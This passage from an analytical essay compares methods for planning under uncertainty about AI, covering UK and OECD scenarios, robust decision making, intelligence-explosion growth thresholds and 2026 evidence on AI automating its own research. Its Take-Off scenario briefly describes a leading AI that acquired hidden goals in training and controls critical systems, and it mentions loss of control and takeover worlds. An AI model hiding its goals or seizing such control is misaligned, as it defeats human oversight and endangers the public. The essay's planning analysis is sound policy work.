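Comparing outcomes in pairs makes the third step manageable, because it is easier to judge whether two outcomes fit together than whether all five do. Each pair that the experts rule out removes eight of the 32 combinations, since the other three uncertainties have 2³ possible combinations. Some pairs remove the same combinations, but ruling out four pairs can be enough to get from 32 to 13.

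A few judgements about what can't happen may therefore shape the whole set of scenarios. These are judgements of likelihood, because ruling out a combination as implausible means treating its probability as close to zero. For example, in the current scenarios the office generally assumed that people use AI more as it becomes more capable, while accepting that law, limited access or old habits could prevent this. None of its five scenarios combines highly capable AI with low adoption, so a department can't use the set to test a plan against that future.

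### The five scenarios of June 2026

For the June 2026 edition, the office separated AI's effect on jobs from its adoption, bringing the number of uncertainties to six, and rewrote every narrative to reflect recent events. It scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty. The scale covers only what is plausible for 2030, so even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially more capable than today's.

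| Scenario | Capability | Breadth of access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028, organisations give AI little autonomy, and AI adds little to economic growth. In Open Frontier, AI is equally limited, but models that anyone can download nearly match the best proprietary ones. Many countries then compete, and criminals gain powerful tools. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, AI is equally capable, but firms fully automate many roles, only half of the displaced workers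 find new jobs, and most of the profits go abroad. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at almost all cognitive work. The leading system has acquired hidden goals in training and has significant control over critical systems.

The scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score, yet unemployment is stable in one and at recession levels in the other. A labour ministry with a perfect forecast of AI's abilities would still not know which to prepare for. This is a strong reason to write scenarios as well as forecast capabilities.

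The office put the likelihood of each scenario "outside the scope" of its work, and argued that collecting data or calculating probabilities cannot resolve deep uncertainty. A better reason is that the scenarios leave out anything the UK government might do, so that departments can use them to test policies. A probability for Transformation Economy would therefore be based on the government doing nothing in response, and would be out of date once ministers acted.

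But the office expressed views about likelihood elsewhere in the same document. It expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI. Readers have to infer that this counts against Open Frontier, the scenario in which many companies and countries compete.

### The OECD's four trajectories

The UK scenarios vary in six ways, whereas the four OECD trajectories described earlier (progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates) differ mainly in the pace of technical progress. Hobbs and colleagues give arguments for and against each trajectory, along with a historical precedent. For a stall, the precedent is the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. For a slowdown, it is the discovery of new antibiotics, which slowed after the 1960s, when researchers had used up the easy finds. For continued progress, it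 is the power of computer chips, which doubled roughly every two years for five decades. For acceleration, it is the cost of DNA sequencing, which fell faster than exponentially between 2000 and 2020. These precedents show that a technology can follow any of the four paths, but not how often each path occurs, which a forecaster would want to know.

Hobbs and colleagues also wrote variants in which some abilities advance without others. In "Forgetful AI", a variant of "continues", AI becomes creative and good at checking its own reasoning but struggles to retain anything new after training. They scored this AI lower on memory, and also on social skill and problem solving, because people rely on memory for both. A planner can learn from this variant that one missing ability could make AI much less useful in a job that depends on knowing the customers, even if AI advances quickly in other ways.

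The UK and OECD sets differ on the slowest plausible future. In the OECD's "stalls" scenario, the best AI of 2030 closely resembles that of 2025. The UK set has no equivalent, since even in Slow Burn, AI is well ahead of 2026 systems. The OECD team used information up to October 2025, and the UK scenarios came out eight months later, so UK officials may have decided that a stall had become implausible. Or they may have thought it possible but not worth one of five places. Readers would know which if the officials had given even a rough probability for a stall.

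### Robust decision making

A planner who has a set of scenarios still needs a way to choose between plans. In *robust decision making*, a method RAND researchers developed in the early 2000s, planners repeatedly search for weaknesses in their plans.

1. Propose a plan, and decide what would count as failure.
2. Run the plan through many futures, often thousands, using a computer model that combines different values of the uncertain factors.
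3. Find the futures in which the plan fails, and describe what they have in common.
4. Revise the plan to deal with those failures, and go back to step 2.
5. When revisions stop helping, compare the remaining plans, and ask how likely their failures would have to be to change the choice.

Suppose a government wants to prepare for AI taking people's jobs. The table gives invented costs, in billions of pounds, for three plans in two futures. A plan's *regret* in each future is its cost minus that of the cheapest plan in that future.

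| Plan | Cost if few people lose jobs | Cost if many do | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait and see | 0 | 30 | 20 |
| Build a full support scheme now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Build a small scheme that can expand | 2 | 12 | 2 |

The government first considers waiting, which fails badly if many people lose their jobs. Building the full scheme solves that problem but wastes £10 billion if few do. The expandable scheme is never more than £2 billion worse than the best choice.

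This method uses probabilities only at the end. If *q* is the probability that many people lose their jobs, the expected costs of the three plans are 30*q*, 10 and 2 + 10*q*. The expandable scheme is cheapest whenever *q* is between 10% and 80%. An official who thinks *q* is 15% and another who thinks it is 75% should choose the same plan, so they have no practical reason to keep arguing about the number. But an official who thinks it is 5% should prefer to wait. The probability can therefore be much less precise, which is a good reason to leave it until last, but the choice of plan still depends on it.

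If the government added more futures to the model, it might find that the expandable scheme fails when job losses peak within six months but expansion takes a year. Sarma and colleagues raise this problem for real policy. Retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years of legislation and administration, so a government that starts only when it sees mass layoffs will be too late for many workers. The government could revise the scheme by passing a law on emergency payments in advance.

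Mengesha and colleagues tried a simpler version of robust decision making for AI emergencies, with human ratings in place of a computer model. They considered four threats: AI-enabled biological attacks, AI-enabled cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and concentration of power. For each threat they chose three features with two possible values each, such as intended or unintended harm, and collected scenarios for all eight combinations. They rated how much various government capabilities would help in each scenario, and ranked the capabilities under several decision rules without giving any scenario a weight.

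Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. If that result is reliable, a government could start on both before deciding how cautious it wants to be. But when the researchers counted only capabilities that would stop the crisis, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified most often, in 32%. The researchers rated only 13 of their 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so the exercise shows how the method works but is weak evidence for any particular ranking.

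Ranking capabilities by the share of scenarios in which they help also gives every scenario equal weight, which works much like assigning equal probabilities. Adding more scenarios of one kind changes the ranking. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency drew up a list of national capabilities from 15 planning scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and the list leaned towards terrorism as a result. Mengesha and colleagues tried to limit this bias by fixing the features before collecting scenarios, but they acknowledge that most of their scenarios are closer to Take-Off than to Slow Burn. Choosing the plan with the smallest maximum regret avoids counting scenarios, but a single extreme scenario can then determine the choice.

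### Planning for AGI as a defence contingency

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to treat forecasts of AGI the way defence planners treat contingencies. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan, or for another attack like that of 11 September 2001, without first agreeing on how likely either is. They look for situations that are plausible, serious and hard to handle, especially those nobody has prepared for. A government following this advice would write response plans for several AI futures, including one in which AGI arrives within a few years, instead of trying to settle when AGI will arrive.

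They also argue that a bare probability omits what a decision-maker most needs to know, which is how much a particular action would change it. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening and would cost £500 million. A measure that cuts the chance to 10% is worth £50 million on average, while one that cuts it to 19% is worth only £5 million, yet the original forecast is 20% in both cases.

This is a good objection to bare forecasts but not to probabilities, since the 10% and the 19% are probabilities too. Sarma and colleagues accept this and propose asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how AI timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic choices, and using the answers alongside scenarios. A bare probability can be enough when the decision-maker only wants to prepare for an event, not prevent it. For example, a householder can use the chance of a flood to decide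 whether to buy insurance.

A government that follows the defence example will soon run out of money, because far more situations are plausible and serious than it can prepare for. Sarma and colleagues admit that fear of being underprepared can justify almost any amount of spending, while the losses from overreacting, such as research that nobody pursues, are hard to see. They would start with investments that are useful in many futures, including technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems and forums for international coordination. These are sensible but easy choices. Scenarios without probabilities give no basis for deciding whether to adopt a costly safety rule that is worthwhile only if AGI is near.

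For such decisions, Sarma and colleagues recommend *triggers*, which are observable events chosen in advance to prompt a decision or a review. Their examples are AI independently completing software projects that take several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. However, they want these events to prompt a reassessment, not an automatic response. AI has already reached many milestones that once seemed remarkable, such as passing professional examinations, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy.

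### Contrast, overlap and readers' own odds

Experts who vote for the most diverse scenarios will tend to pass over likely futures that resemble one another. Like the UK office, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, sought contrast, choosing the five scenarios in *The future of AI* "not only for plausibility" but also for their diversity and power to provoke thought. Contrast is mostly a strength when scenarios are used to test plans, because a plan that survives five very different futures will probably survive many of those in between, though perhaps not all. A welfare system, for example, could cope with few job losses, and with losses large enough to trigger emergency payments, but fail people when losses are just below that level.

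Overlap between scenarios does little harm in this kind of test, because a weakness that appears in two similar futures still needs fixing. It matters more when people count scenarios to estimate a policy's chance of success, because a policy that works in four of the five UK scenarios does not therefore have an 80% chance of working.

Readers can also supply their own probabilities when scenarios come without them. The UK's Department of Health and Social Care adapted the government's scenarios to test its strategies, but it assumed AI would be highly capable and used only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. That may have been a sound judgement, but the department in effect gave slow progress a probability near zero, so it did not test its strategies against AI being less capable than expected. A health service counting on AI to save staff time would need that test.

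Those who defend leaving out probabilities can reply that publishing them would make this worse, because officials would plan for the likeliest future and ignore the rest. Climate scientists have had the same argument about their emissions scenarios. The risk is real, but the health department concentrated on the futures it thought most relevant even though no odds had been published. If officials are going to favor some futures anyway, they should write down the odds they assign to them.

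### How imagined futures can mislead

*The Rise of the Futurists* (Montgomery and Nelson, 2020), a critique for the Brookings Institution, argues that scenarios about AI can distort the judgement of the officials who commission them. Officials may fix on one scenario and neglect the others. Frightening scenarios can lead them to ignore probability altogether.

People also tend to find a detailed story more likely than a bare one, although each added event makes it less likely. Take-Off includes a sharp acceleration in AI progress, a public-private partnership that controls the best American systems, a nationalised Chinese AI sector and an AI that hides its goals. If each of these had a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be only 24%.

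Montgomery and Nelson's main historical example comes from RAND, where Kahn had worked. Citing the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, they report that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although one was highly unlikely. Planning for surprise encouraged the military to keep nuclear weapons ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely. They see a similar error in the "one percent doctrine", under which US officials treated a 1% chance of a threat as a certainty, and which they link to the excessive alarm about Iraq's weapons programmes. A government that prepared only for Take-Off could make a similar mistake, for example by rushing AI into its defences before it was reliable.

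But Montgomery and Nelson don't recommend going back to probabilities alone. They note that US agencies failed to act on warnings about aircraft as weapons before September 2001 because they thought the plot highly unlikely. They also cite a scenario that worked well, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack called Dark Winter. It showed that hospitals could not take a surge of patients and that state and federal officials would clash over policy. Those lessons were useful for other epidemics too, so their value didn't depend on how likely a smallpox attack was.

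Montgomery and Nelson advise writers to keep scenarios realistic by changing as little about the future as they can and avoiding "heroic assumptions" about technology. This advice would exclude many fantasies, but it is risky for AI. The Government Office for Science cites METR's estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. A cautious writer who assumed that the length would keep doubling about every seven months, as it had before, would have predicted about 40 minutes. An editor following Montgomery and Nelson's advice in 2024 could reasonably have rejected a scenario with 12-hour tasks as far-fetched.

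## The case for classifying regimes

The cautious writer of 2024 wrongly assumed that the doubling time would stay the same. People who classify futures into regimes would have questioned that assumption first. They argue that some uncertainties affect only when something happens, while others affect what kind of future follows, and that a planner should work out the kind of future before arguing about the date.

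Suppose each safety law takes two years to pass, and AI's capability doubles every year. AI will be four times as capable when a law passes as when work on it began. Lawmakers can allow for that, whether the most worrying systems arrive in 2028 or 2038. But if each doubling takes less time than the last, AI improves by a larger factor while each new law is being passed, and no fixed allowance will remain enough. Lawmakers could have a correct forecast of the arrival date and still be using a procedure that can't keep up.

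Someone who classifies regimes therefore looks for the threshold first, then asks which side of it the world is on. Finding the threshold is useful even if nobody can yet answer that question, because people then know what to measure.

### The growth threshold

The clearest AI example is an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) derives the threshold from a standard model in the economics of innovation. Let *A* be the quality of AI software, such as how much research it can do per unit of computing power.

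1. The speed of progress depends on research effort *E* and on the level already reached: d*A*/d*t* = *E*^λ *A*^(1−β). Here λ is the return to research effort, so 1% more effort makes progress about λ% faster, and β is how fast ideas get harder to find as *A* rises.
2. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, *E*^λ *A*^(−β).
3. If a fixed number of people do the research, *E* is constant and the growth rate falls as *A* rises. Steady growth then requires ever more researchers.
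4. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *E* rises in proportion to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many automated researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^λ × *A*^(−β), or *A*^(λ−β).

Growth speeds up if λ exceeds β, stays steady if they are equal, and slows if λ is smaller. The table shows this for three cases in which the first doubling of *A* takes a year.

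| λ − β | Change in growth rate with each doubling of *A* | Time for a thousandfold improvement | Improvement over the first, second and third two-year periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% faster | 5.8 years | 4.5-fold, 8.6-fold, 47-fold |
| 0 | None | 10 years | 4-fold each time |
| −0.2 | 13% slower | 20 years | 3.7-fold, 2.8-fold, 2.4-fold |

Lawmakers who need two years could cope with the cases in the bottom two rows but not the one in the top row. Unfortunately, the three cases look much alike at first. After two years, *A* has risen 3.7-fold to 4.5-fold, depending on the case, and few measures of AI are good enough to detect the difference.

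Hobbs and colleagues also separated their OECD scenarios by whether doublings get shorter or longer, but they chose the rates by judgement. Here the rates follow from λ and β, which researchers can try to estimate.

### Which side of the threshold?

Growth speeds up when the ratio λ/β is above 1. We can estimate this ratio from past data even if nobody knows λ and β separately. When growth is steady, rising research effort exactly offsets the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so λ/β equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* offered early techniques for estimating the ratio.

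*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a new estimate with those of Ho and Whitfill, Davidson and Houlden, and Erdil and colleagues. In the new estimate, AI software became about 2.5 times as efficient each year, while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. The corresponding continuous growth rates are 0.92 and 0.86, a ratio of 1.07.

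| Evidence | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer vision (Davidson and Houlden) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Efficiency of running AI models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer chess (Erdil and colleagues) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but four of the five ranges include values on both sides of it. Tadepalli's estimate would have fallen below 1 if the growth rate of research staff had been 0.93 instead of 0.86. An earlier analysis, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, gave a range of 1 to 4, with the threshold at the bottom.

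The estimated ratio could also be too high or too low because of the data. Chan and colleagues point out that computing power grew rapidly throughout the period, so some gains that researchers credit to better software may have depended on more chips, which would make the true ratio lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise the ratio. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting how many people published papers, a rough proxy for an industry that publishes less and less of its work.

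If the ratio is above 1, the difference λ − β determines how fast growth speeds up. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's figures to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times faster, which is hard to believe because researchers often duplicate one another's work. Tadepalli's model caps λ at 1 for this reason. With λ = 1 and the same ratio, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. The cap changes the date but not the regime, which is the kind of robustness that people who classify regimes hope for.

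These calculations assume that AI can do all of the research. Tadepalli drops that assumption and finds that two things must improve fast enough: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. If only the share grows, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks. If only efficiency grows, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. Each has its own returns ratio, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates the ratio at 3.45 for the share of tasks (range 0.60 to 8.22) and, as noted above, 1.07 for efficiency.

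Tadepalli then drew values for the uncertain inputs 200,000 times, and growth became self-sustaining in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the input ranges only span the published evidence. The more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about which regime applies, more than learning all the other inputs together. A government with a small budget for measuring AI could use this to decide what to measure, even if it doesn't accept the 49% figure.

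Computing power for experiments is a further limit, which neither set of estimates includes. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest that software alone could not sustain an explosion, according to Chan and colleagues.

### Growth without a singularity

When λ − β is 0.2, the formula makes *A* infinite after about 7.7 years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this *singularity* comes partly from the choice of formula. If the speed of progress is proportional to a power of *A*, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. But if the speed is proportional to *A* log *A*, *A* grows faster than any exponential while staying finite at every date.

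Ord also highlights the *generation time*, the time each AI takes to produce its successor. If this can't fall below some minimum, *A* can't reach infinity at a finite date, however much better each successor is. Training a leading model can take three months or more, which would allow at most four generations a year.

There are therefore at least two regimes above the threshold, and the sign of λ − β alone does not distinguish them. The difference hardly matters for most planning, because both regimes would move too fast for a legislature that needs two years to act. Physical limits would also end the acceleration long before infinity, as both Ord and Chan et al. accept.

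### Classifying by questions or by history

In 2023 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak published "Five Worlds of AI", which classifies AI futures with a decision tree. The first question is whether AI progress will fizzle out. If so, the world is "AI-Fizzle". If not, the next question is whether civilisation will continue in a recognisable form, and the last is whether the result will be good for people. If civilisation stays recognisable, the world is "Futurama" if the result is good and "AI-Dystopia" if it is bad. If it does not, the world is "Singularia" if the result is good and "Paperclipalypse", in which AI wipes out humanity, if it is bad.

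Aaronson and Barak modelled their worlds on Russell Impagliazzo's five worlds of 1995, which describe how hard certain computational problems could turn out to be. Impagliazzo's worlds follow from mathematical statements that are either true or false, so people already live in one of them without knowing which. Aaronson and Barak acknowledged that their own worlds are extreme cases, that mixtures are possible, and that humanity could move from one world to another. They did not assign probabilities to the worlds.

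The tree helps someone who expects AI to stall and someone who expects it to be misused find the question they answer differently. It is less useful for identifying regimes, because Futurama and AI-Dystopia rest on similar technical assumptions and differ largely in a judgement about who benefits, which a government can't measure directly. Scales of impact have a similar difficulty, including the Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by how much they change the world.

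The economist Robin Hanson looked for regimes in economic history instead. In "Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes" (2000), Hanson found that three modes of exponential growth were a good fit for estimates of world output over two million years. Output doubled about every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in farming and every 6.3 years in industry. The world economy does not yet double that fast because, in Hanson's model, it is still partly in the farming mode. The move to farming made growth about 246 times faster, and the move to industry about 144 times faster. If another mode arrived with a similar jump, output would double every 9 to 16 days.

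This is a striking use of regimes, since nobody extrapolating within the industrial mode would predict it. But it rests on two past transitions, and the output figures for most of the two million years are little better than guesses. The same history also fits an account without modes. Ord describes 1993 work by Michael Kremer, which found that over the past million years population grew at a rate roughly proportional to its size, a smooth acceleration under one rule. Researchers can treat farming and industry as new regimes or as stages of a single one, depending on which curve they fit, and there are too few transitions to settle which is right.

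### Recognising a recession

Economists have much more practice with recessions, which are frequent enough to study as a group. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organisation whose dates most US economists accept, defines a recession as a significant fall in activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. An NBER committee decides when each recession began and ended.

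The committee is usually late. In December 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers had collapsed, it announced that a recession had begun in December 2007. The recession ended in June 2009, but the committee didn't announce this until fifteen months later. Its fastest announcement took four months, in 2020, when the pandemic halted much of the economy. The delay is partly deliberate, since the committee waits for revised data so that it won't have to change its mind.

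James Hamilton's regime-switching model, published in 1989, replaces the committee's judgement with a calculation. It assumes the economy is always in one of two hidden states, each with its own average growth rate, and switches between them at random. Hamilton estimated from US data for the early 1950s to 1984 that output grew by about 1.2% a quarter in one state and shrank by about 0.4% in the other. The growing state had roughly a 90% chance of continuing into the next quarter, and the shrinking state roughly 75%. Expansions therefore lasted about ten quarters on average and recessions about four. The model's recession dates closely matched the NBER's.

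A simplified version shows why recognition takes time. Suppose an economist is certain that the economy was growing last quarter, so that the chance of recession now is 10%. Output then shrinks by 0.4%. If quarterly figures typically vary by 0.8 percentage points around the average for each regime, this result is about 7.4 times as likely in a recession as in an expansion. That raises the probability to only 45%, because a single bad quarter could be noise. A second quarter like it raises the probability to 83%. By then the economist has waited six months, plus the time statisticians take to publish the figures.

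Marcelle Chauvet and Jeremy Piger tested methods of this kind in 2008, using only the data available at each date over the previous 30 years. The methods identified the NBER's turning points with no false alarms and detected the ends of recessions much sooner than the NBER did.

This is the best track record that regime classification has, but economists had studied many recessions and knew how they differed from expansions before they tried to classify them. Nobody has yet seen AI research sustain its own acceleration, so there are no data for estimating what that regime would look like.

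### Warning signs in lakes

Ecologists have tried to detect regime shifts before they happen. A clear lake can absorb fertiliser from nearby farms for years, then turn murky within a season or two, and it may stay murky even after the farms cut back. In 2009 Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed evidence that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach the threshold for such a shift.

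If a fraction *a* of each disturbance remains at the next measurement, successive measurements have a correlation of *a*, and their variance is proportional to 1/(1 − *a*²). When *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples. Rising correlation and variance should therefore give warning of a threshold, even if nobody knows where it is.

Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tried this on a whole lake. Over several years they gradually added largemouth bass to Peter Lake in Michigan, which reorganised its food web. They also monitored an undisturbed neighbouring lake. The warning signs appeared more than a year before the change was complete.

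Other evidence is less encouraging. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings pointed out in 2012 that researchers often test the warning signals on systems they already know have collapsed. Some systems collapse by chance without approaching any threshold, and in simulations these often showed the signals too. Sarah Burthe and colleagues later checked 126 long-term ecological records and found that the signals often missed abrupt changes and sometimes appeared when none followed.

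Even a good signal gives mostly false alarms if shifts are rare. If 5 lakes in 100 are about to turn murky, and a signal appears in 80% of those and 10% of the rest, it correctly flags 4 lakes and wrongly flags 9 or 10. Fewer than a third of the alarms are right.

The specific signs probably don't carry over to AI, because they rely on a system that returns to a resting point after each disturbance, and AI capability has no resting point. But the arithmetic of false alarms applies to any indicator, including those that companies now publish about AI research.

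### AI research in 2026

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that only evidence from inside AI companies, not public benchmarks, can show how much AI speeds up its own development. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development that AI did by itself, with people supervising only at a high level, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic calculated the 26% by sorting its work into 378 kinds of task, weighting them by staff time and rating how automated each one was. It used its own models to do the rating and did not publish the task list, so nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation.

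Automation on this scale does not by itself show that growth has crossed the threshold. The automation has to speed up research, and the faster research has to speed up progress. Experts disagree about both steps.

Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, concluded that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before, though others at METR disagree. Anthropic also estimated that doubling the pace of overall progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets that as about a 40-fold speed-up of researchers' work, and guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. By its account, the AI Futures Model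 implies about eightfold. If researchers did work five times faster, the pace of progress would already have doubled by Redwood's guess, but would have barely changed by Anthropic's estimate.

Surveys and experiments have not settled the matter. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged the report's staff survey weak evidence, partly because the sample was small and people find it hard to estimate their own speed-up. In its own experiment comparing software developers' work with and without AI, METR (2026) found that more developers were refusing to do half their tasks without AI, even at $50 an hour, and that 30% to 50% were holding back some tasks they didn't want to do unaided. The experiment therefore loses the people and tasks that AI helps most, and loses more of them as AI improves.

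Google's evidence seems to contradict Anthropic's. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI had automated some parts of the work. Decrypt, a technology news site, reported that month that Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Yet on 29 November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities.

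Both statements could have been true all along, though things may have changed in the weeks between them. Suppose harder problems would have slowed progress by 20%, and help from AI made it 25% faster. Since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, the pace would stay the same, and AI would be a major reason. "Recursive self-improvement" is also a loose term. Ord uses it for everything from AI giving slight help to human researchers to AI doing all the work, including cases where the gains fade.

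The threshold depends on what would happen if the number of people and chips stayed fixed, but both have been growing fast at every leading company. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate is therefore not enough to identify the regime. Chan and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic and OpenAI, judge that productivity gains are not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion but are probably getting close, which is a reasonable reading of the evidence. To do better, researchers would need to know how each company divides its spending among staff, experiments and running AI researchers, but the companies don't fully report this.

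### Are the boundaries arbitrary?

Someone who sees a change of regime in a chart has to choose where it starts, and can choose the date that makes the change look largest. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, gives an example using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. If the trend breaks at the release of Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. If it breaks one model later, at Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, or 4.28-fold.

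Short runs of data make this worse. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualised rate of 81-fold in the first quarter of 2026, but thought that growth was unlikely to last because there wasn't enough computing power to serve that many customers.

The objection that regime boundaries are arbitrary is fair when people pick them after looking at the data. It is weaker when a threshold follows from a mechanism. The point where λ equals β follows from the model, so a critic who thinks it is in the wrong place has to dispute the model. Even an arbitrary boundary can be useful if people fix it in advance, as they do with speed limits and the age of adulthood.

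However, a real threshold can matter less than its defenders suggest. If λ − β is 0.01, growth is formally accelerating, but *A* has to double a hundred times before the growth rate doubles. No practical decision would depend on the difference between 0.01 and −0.01. Regimes are most useful when the world is well away from the boundary. Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency is very close to it, so a government learns more from the size of the acceleration than from its sign.

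### Triggers

A classification is of little use to a government if people can apply it only in hindsight. Epoch AI found that its capabilities index had been growing 90% faster since April 2024, but the analysis included a model released in November 2025, so the finding came at least 19 months after the change. Epoch linked the acceleration to reasoning models and a new emphasis in training, not to AI doing the research. Officials who had noticed the acceleration immediately would still have needed to tell these kinds of change apart.

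The usual answer is to fix triggers in advance, so that a government can act without waiting for proof of a new regime. Sarma and colleagues advise basing each trigger on the kind of evidence that fits the policy. Safety measures should respond to what AI can do, because waiting for harm would be too late, while help for workers can respond to observed job losses. Spending on innovation needs no trigger because it is worthwhile on any timeline. They also think annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s.

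A trigger has to go off early enough for people to act. Sarma and colleagues proposed a trigger at the 50% mark for automated AI research. A similar but not identical measure, Anthropic's measure of AI-led work, rose by 25 percentage points in five months. At that pace it would pass 50% in January 2027. If it instead followed the S-shaped curve typical of new technologies, it passed 50% in October 2026. A government that needs two years to legislate should have set its trigger far lower, or enacted the law in advance with powers that take effect only when the trigger goes off.

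Early triggers bring more false alarms, so the response should depend on how reliable the alarm is. Suppose an alarm is right 30% of the time, and either an inspection or a shutdown would prevent a loss of £100 million. The inspection costs £10 million, so it is worth ordering if the probability of the loss is above 10%, and the alarm is reliable enough to justify it. The shutdown costs £50 million and would need a probability above 50%. Officials could inspect at the first alarm and require stronger evidence for a shutdown.

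A government could also wait for two indicators to agree. If each has a 10% chance of a false alarm and they are independent, both give a false alarm 1% of the time. But if each catches 80% of real shifts, both catch only 64%, so the government misses more than a third of them. Sarma and colleagues recommend watching several imperfect signals together, which makes sense for a review, where a false alarm does little harm. It is less clear that this makes sense for an emergency measure that has to work the first time.

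A trigger is useless without a prepared response. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported a statement whose signatories include senior figures at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development, which implies that the tools don't exist yet. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and to require companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms improve. Without such reports, a government would have to rely on the companies' own announcements to learn that its trigger had been met.

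## The case for combining classes with probabilities

A government that has set its triggers still has to decide how much to spend preparing for each one. That depends on how likely the trigger is to be met and on what would probably follow. Scenarios describe what might follow but not how likely it is, and a forecast such as "a 30% chance of AGI by 2035" leaves out how AGI would affect jobs or security.

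In *A Better Crystal Ball* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2020), Philip Tetlock and the national security researcher Peter Scoblic proposed using scenarios and probability forecasts to make up for each other's weaknesses. They took their main example from a RAND report with four scenarios for China in 2050, in which the country dominates the world, leads it, stagnates or falls apart. Officials who learn only that all four are plausible still don't know what to build or buy. A good forecaster can give the odds that a naval skirmish with China will kill at least two Americans by the end of the year, but officials want to know how far China will threaten American interests over decades. Nobody can define "threaten" and "interests" precisely enough to resolve that question. *Future Indices*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, treats this as a gap between what people can measure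 and what they want to measure.

Scoblic and Tetlock wanted planners to write the scenarios first. Forecasters would then give odds on near-term events that would show which scenario was emerging. Researchers studying AI have since put probabilities on the scenarios themselves and asked what would follow if each came about.

If exactly one of the scenarios must occur, the two kinds of forecast can be combined by multiplying the probability of each scenario by the probability of the outcome in that scenario, then adding up the results. For example, if rapid AI progress has a 20% chance and would bring mass unemployment in 30% of cases, while slower progress would bring it in 5%, the overall chance of mass unemployment is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 10%. An official who thinks rapid progress has a 50% chance can keep the other two numbers and get 17.5%. Two officials who disagree about the total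 can also compare their numbers to see whether they disagree about the pace of AI progress or about its effect on employment.

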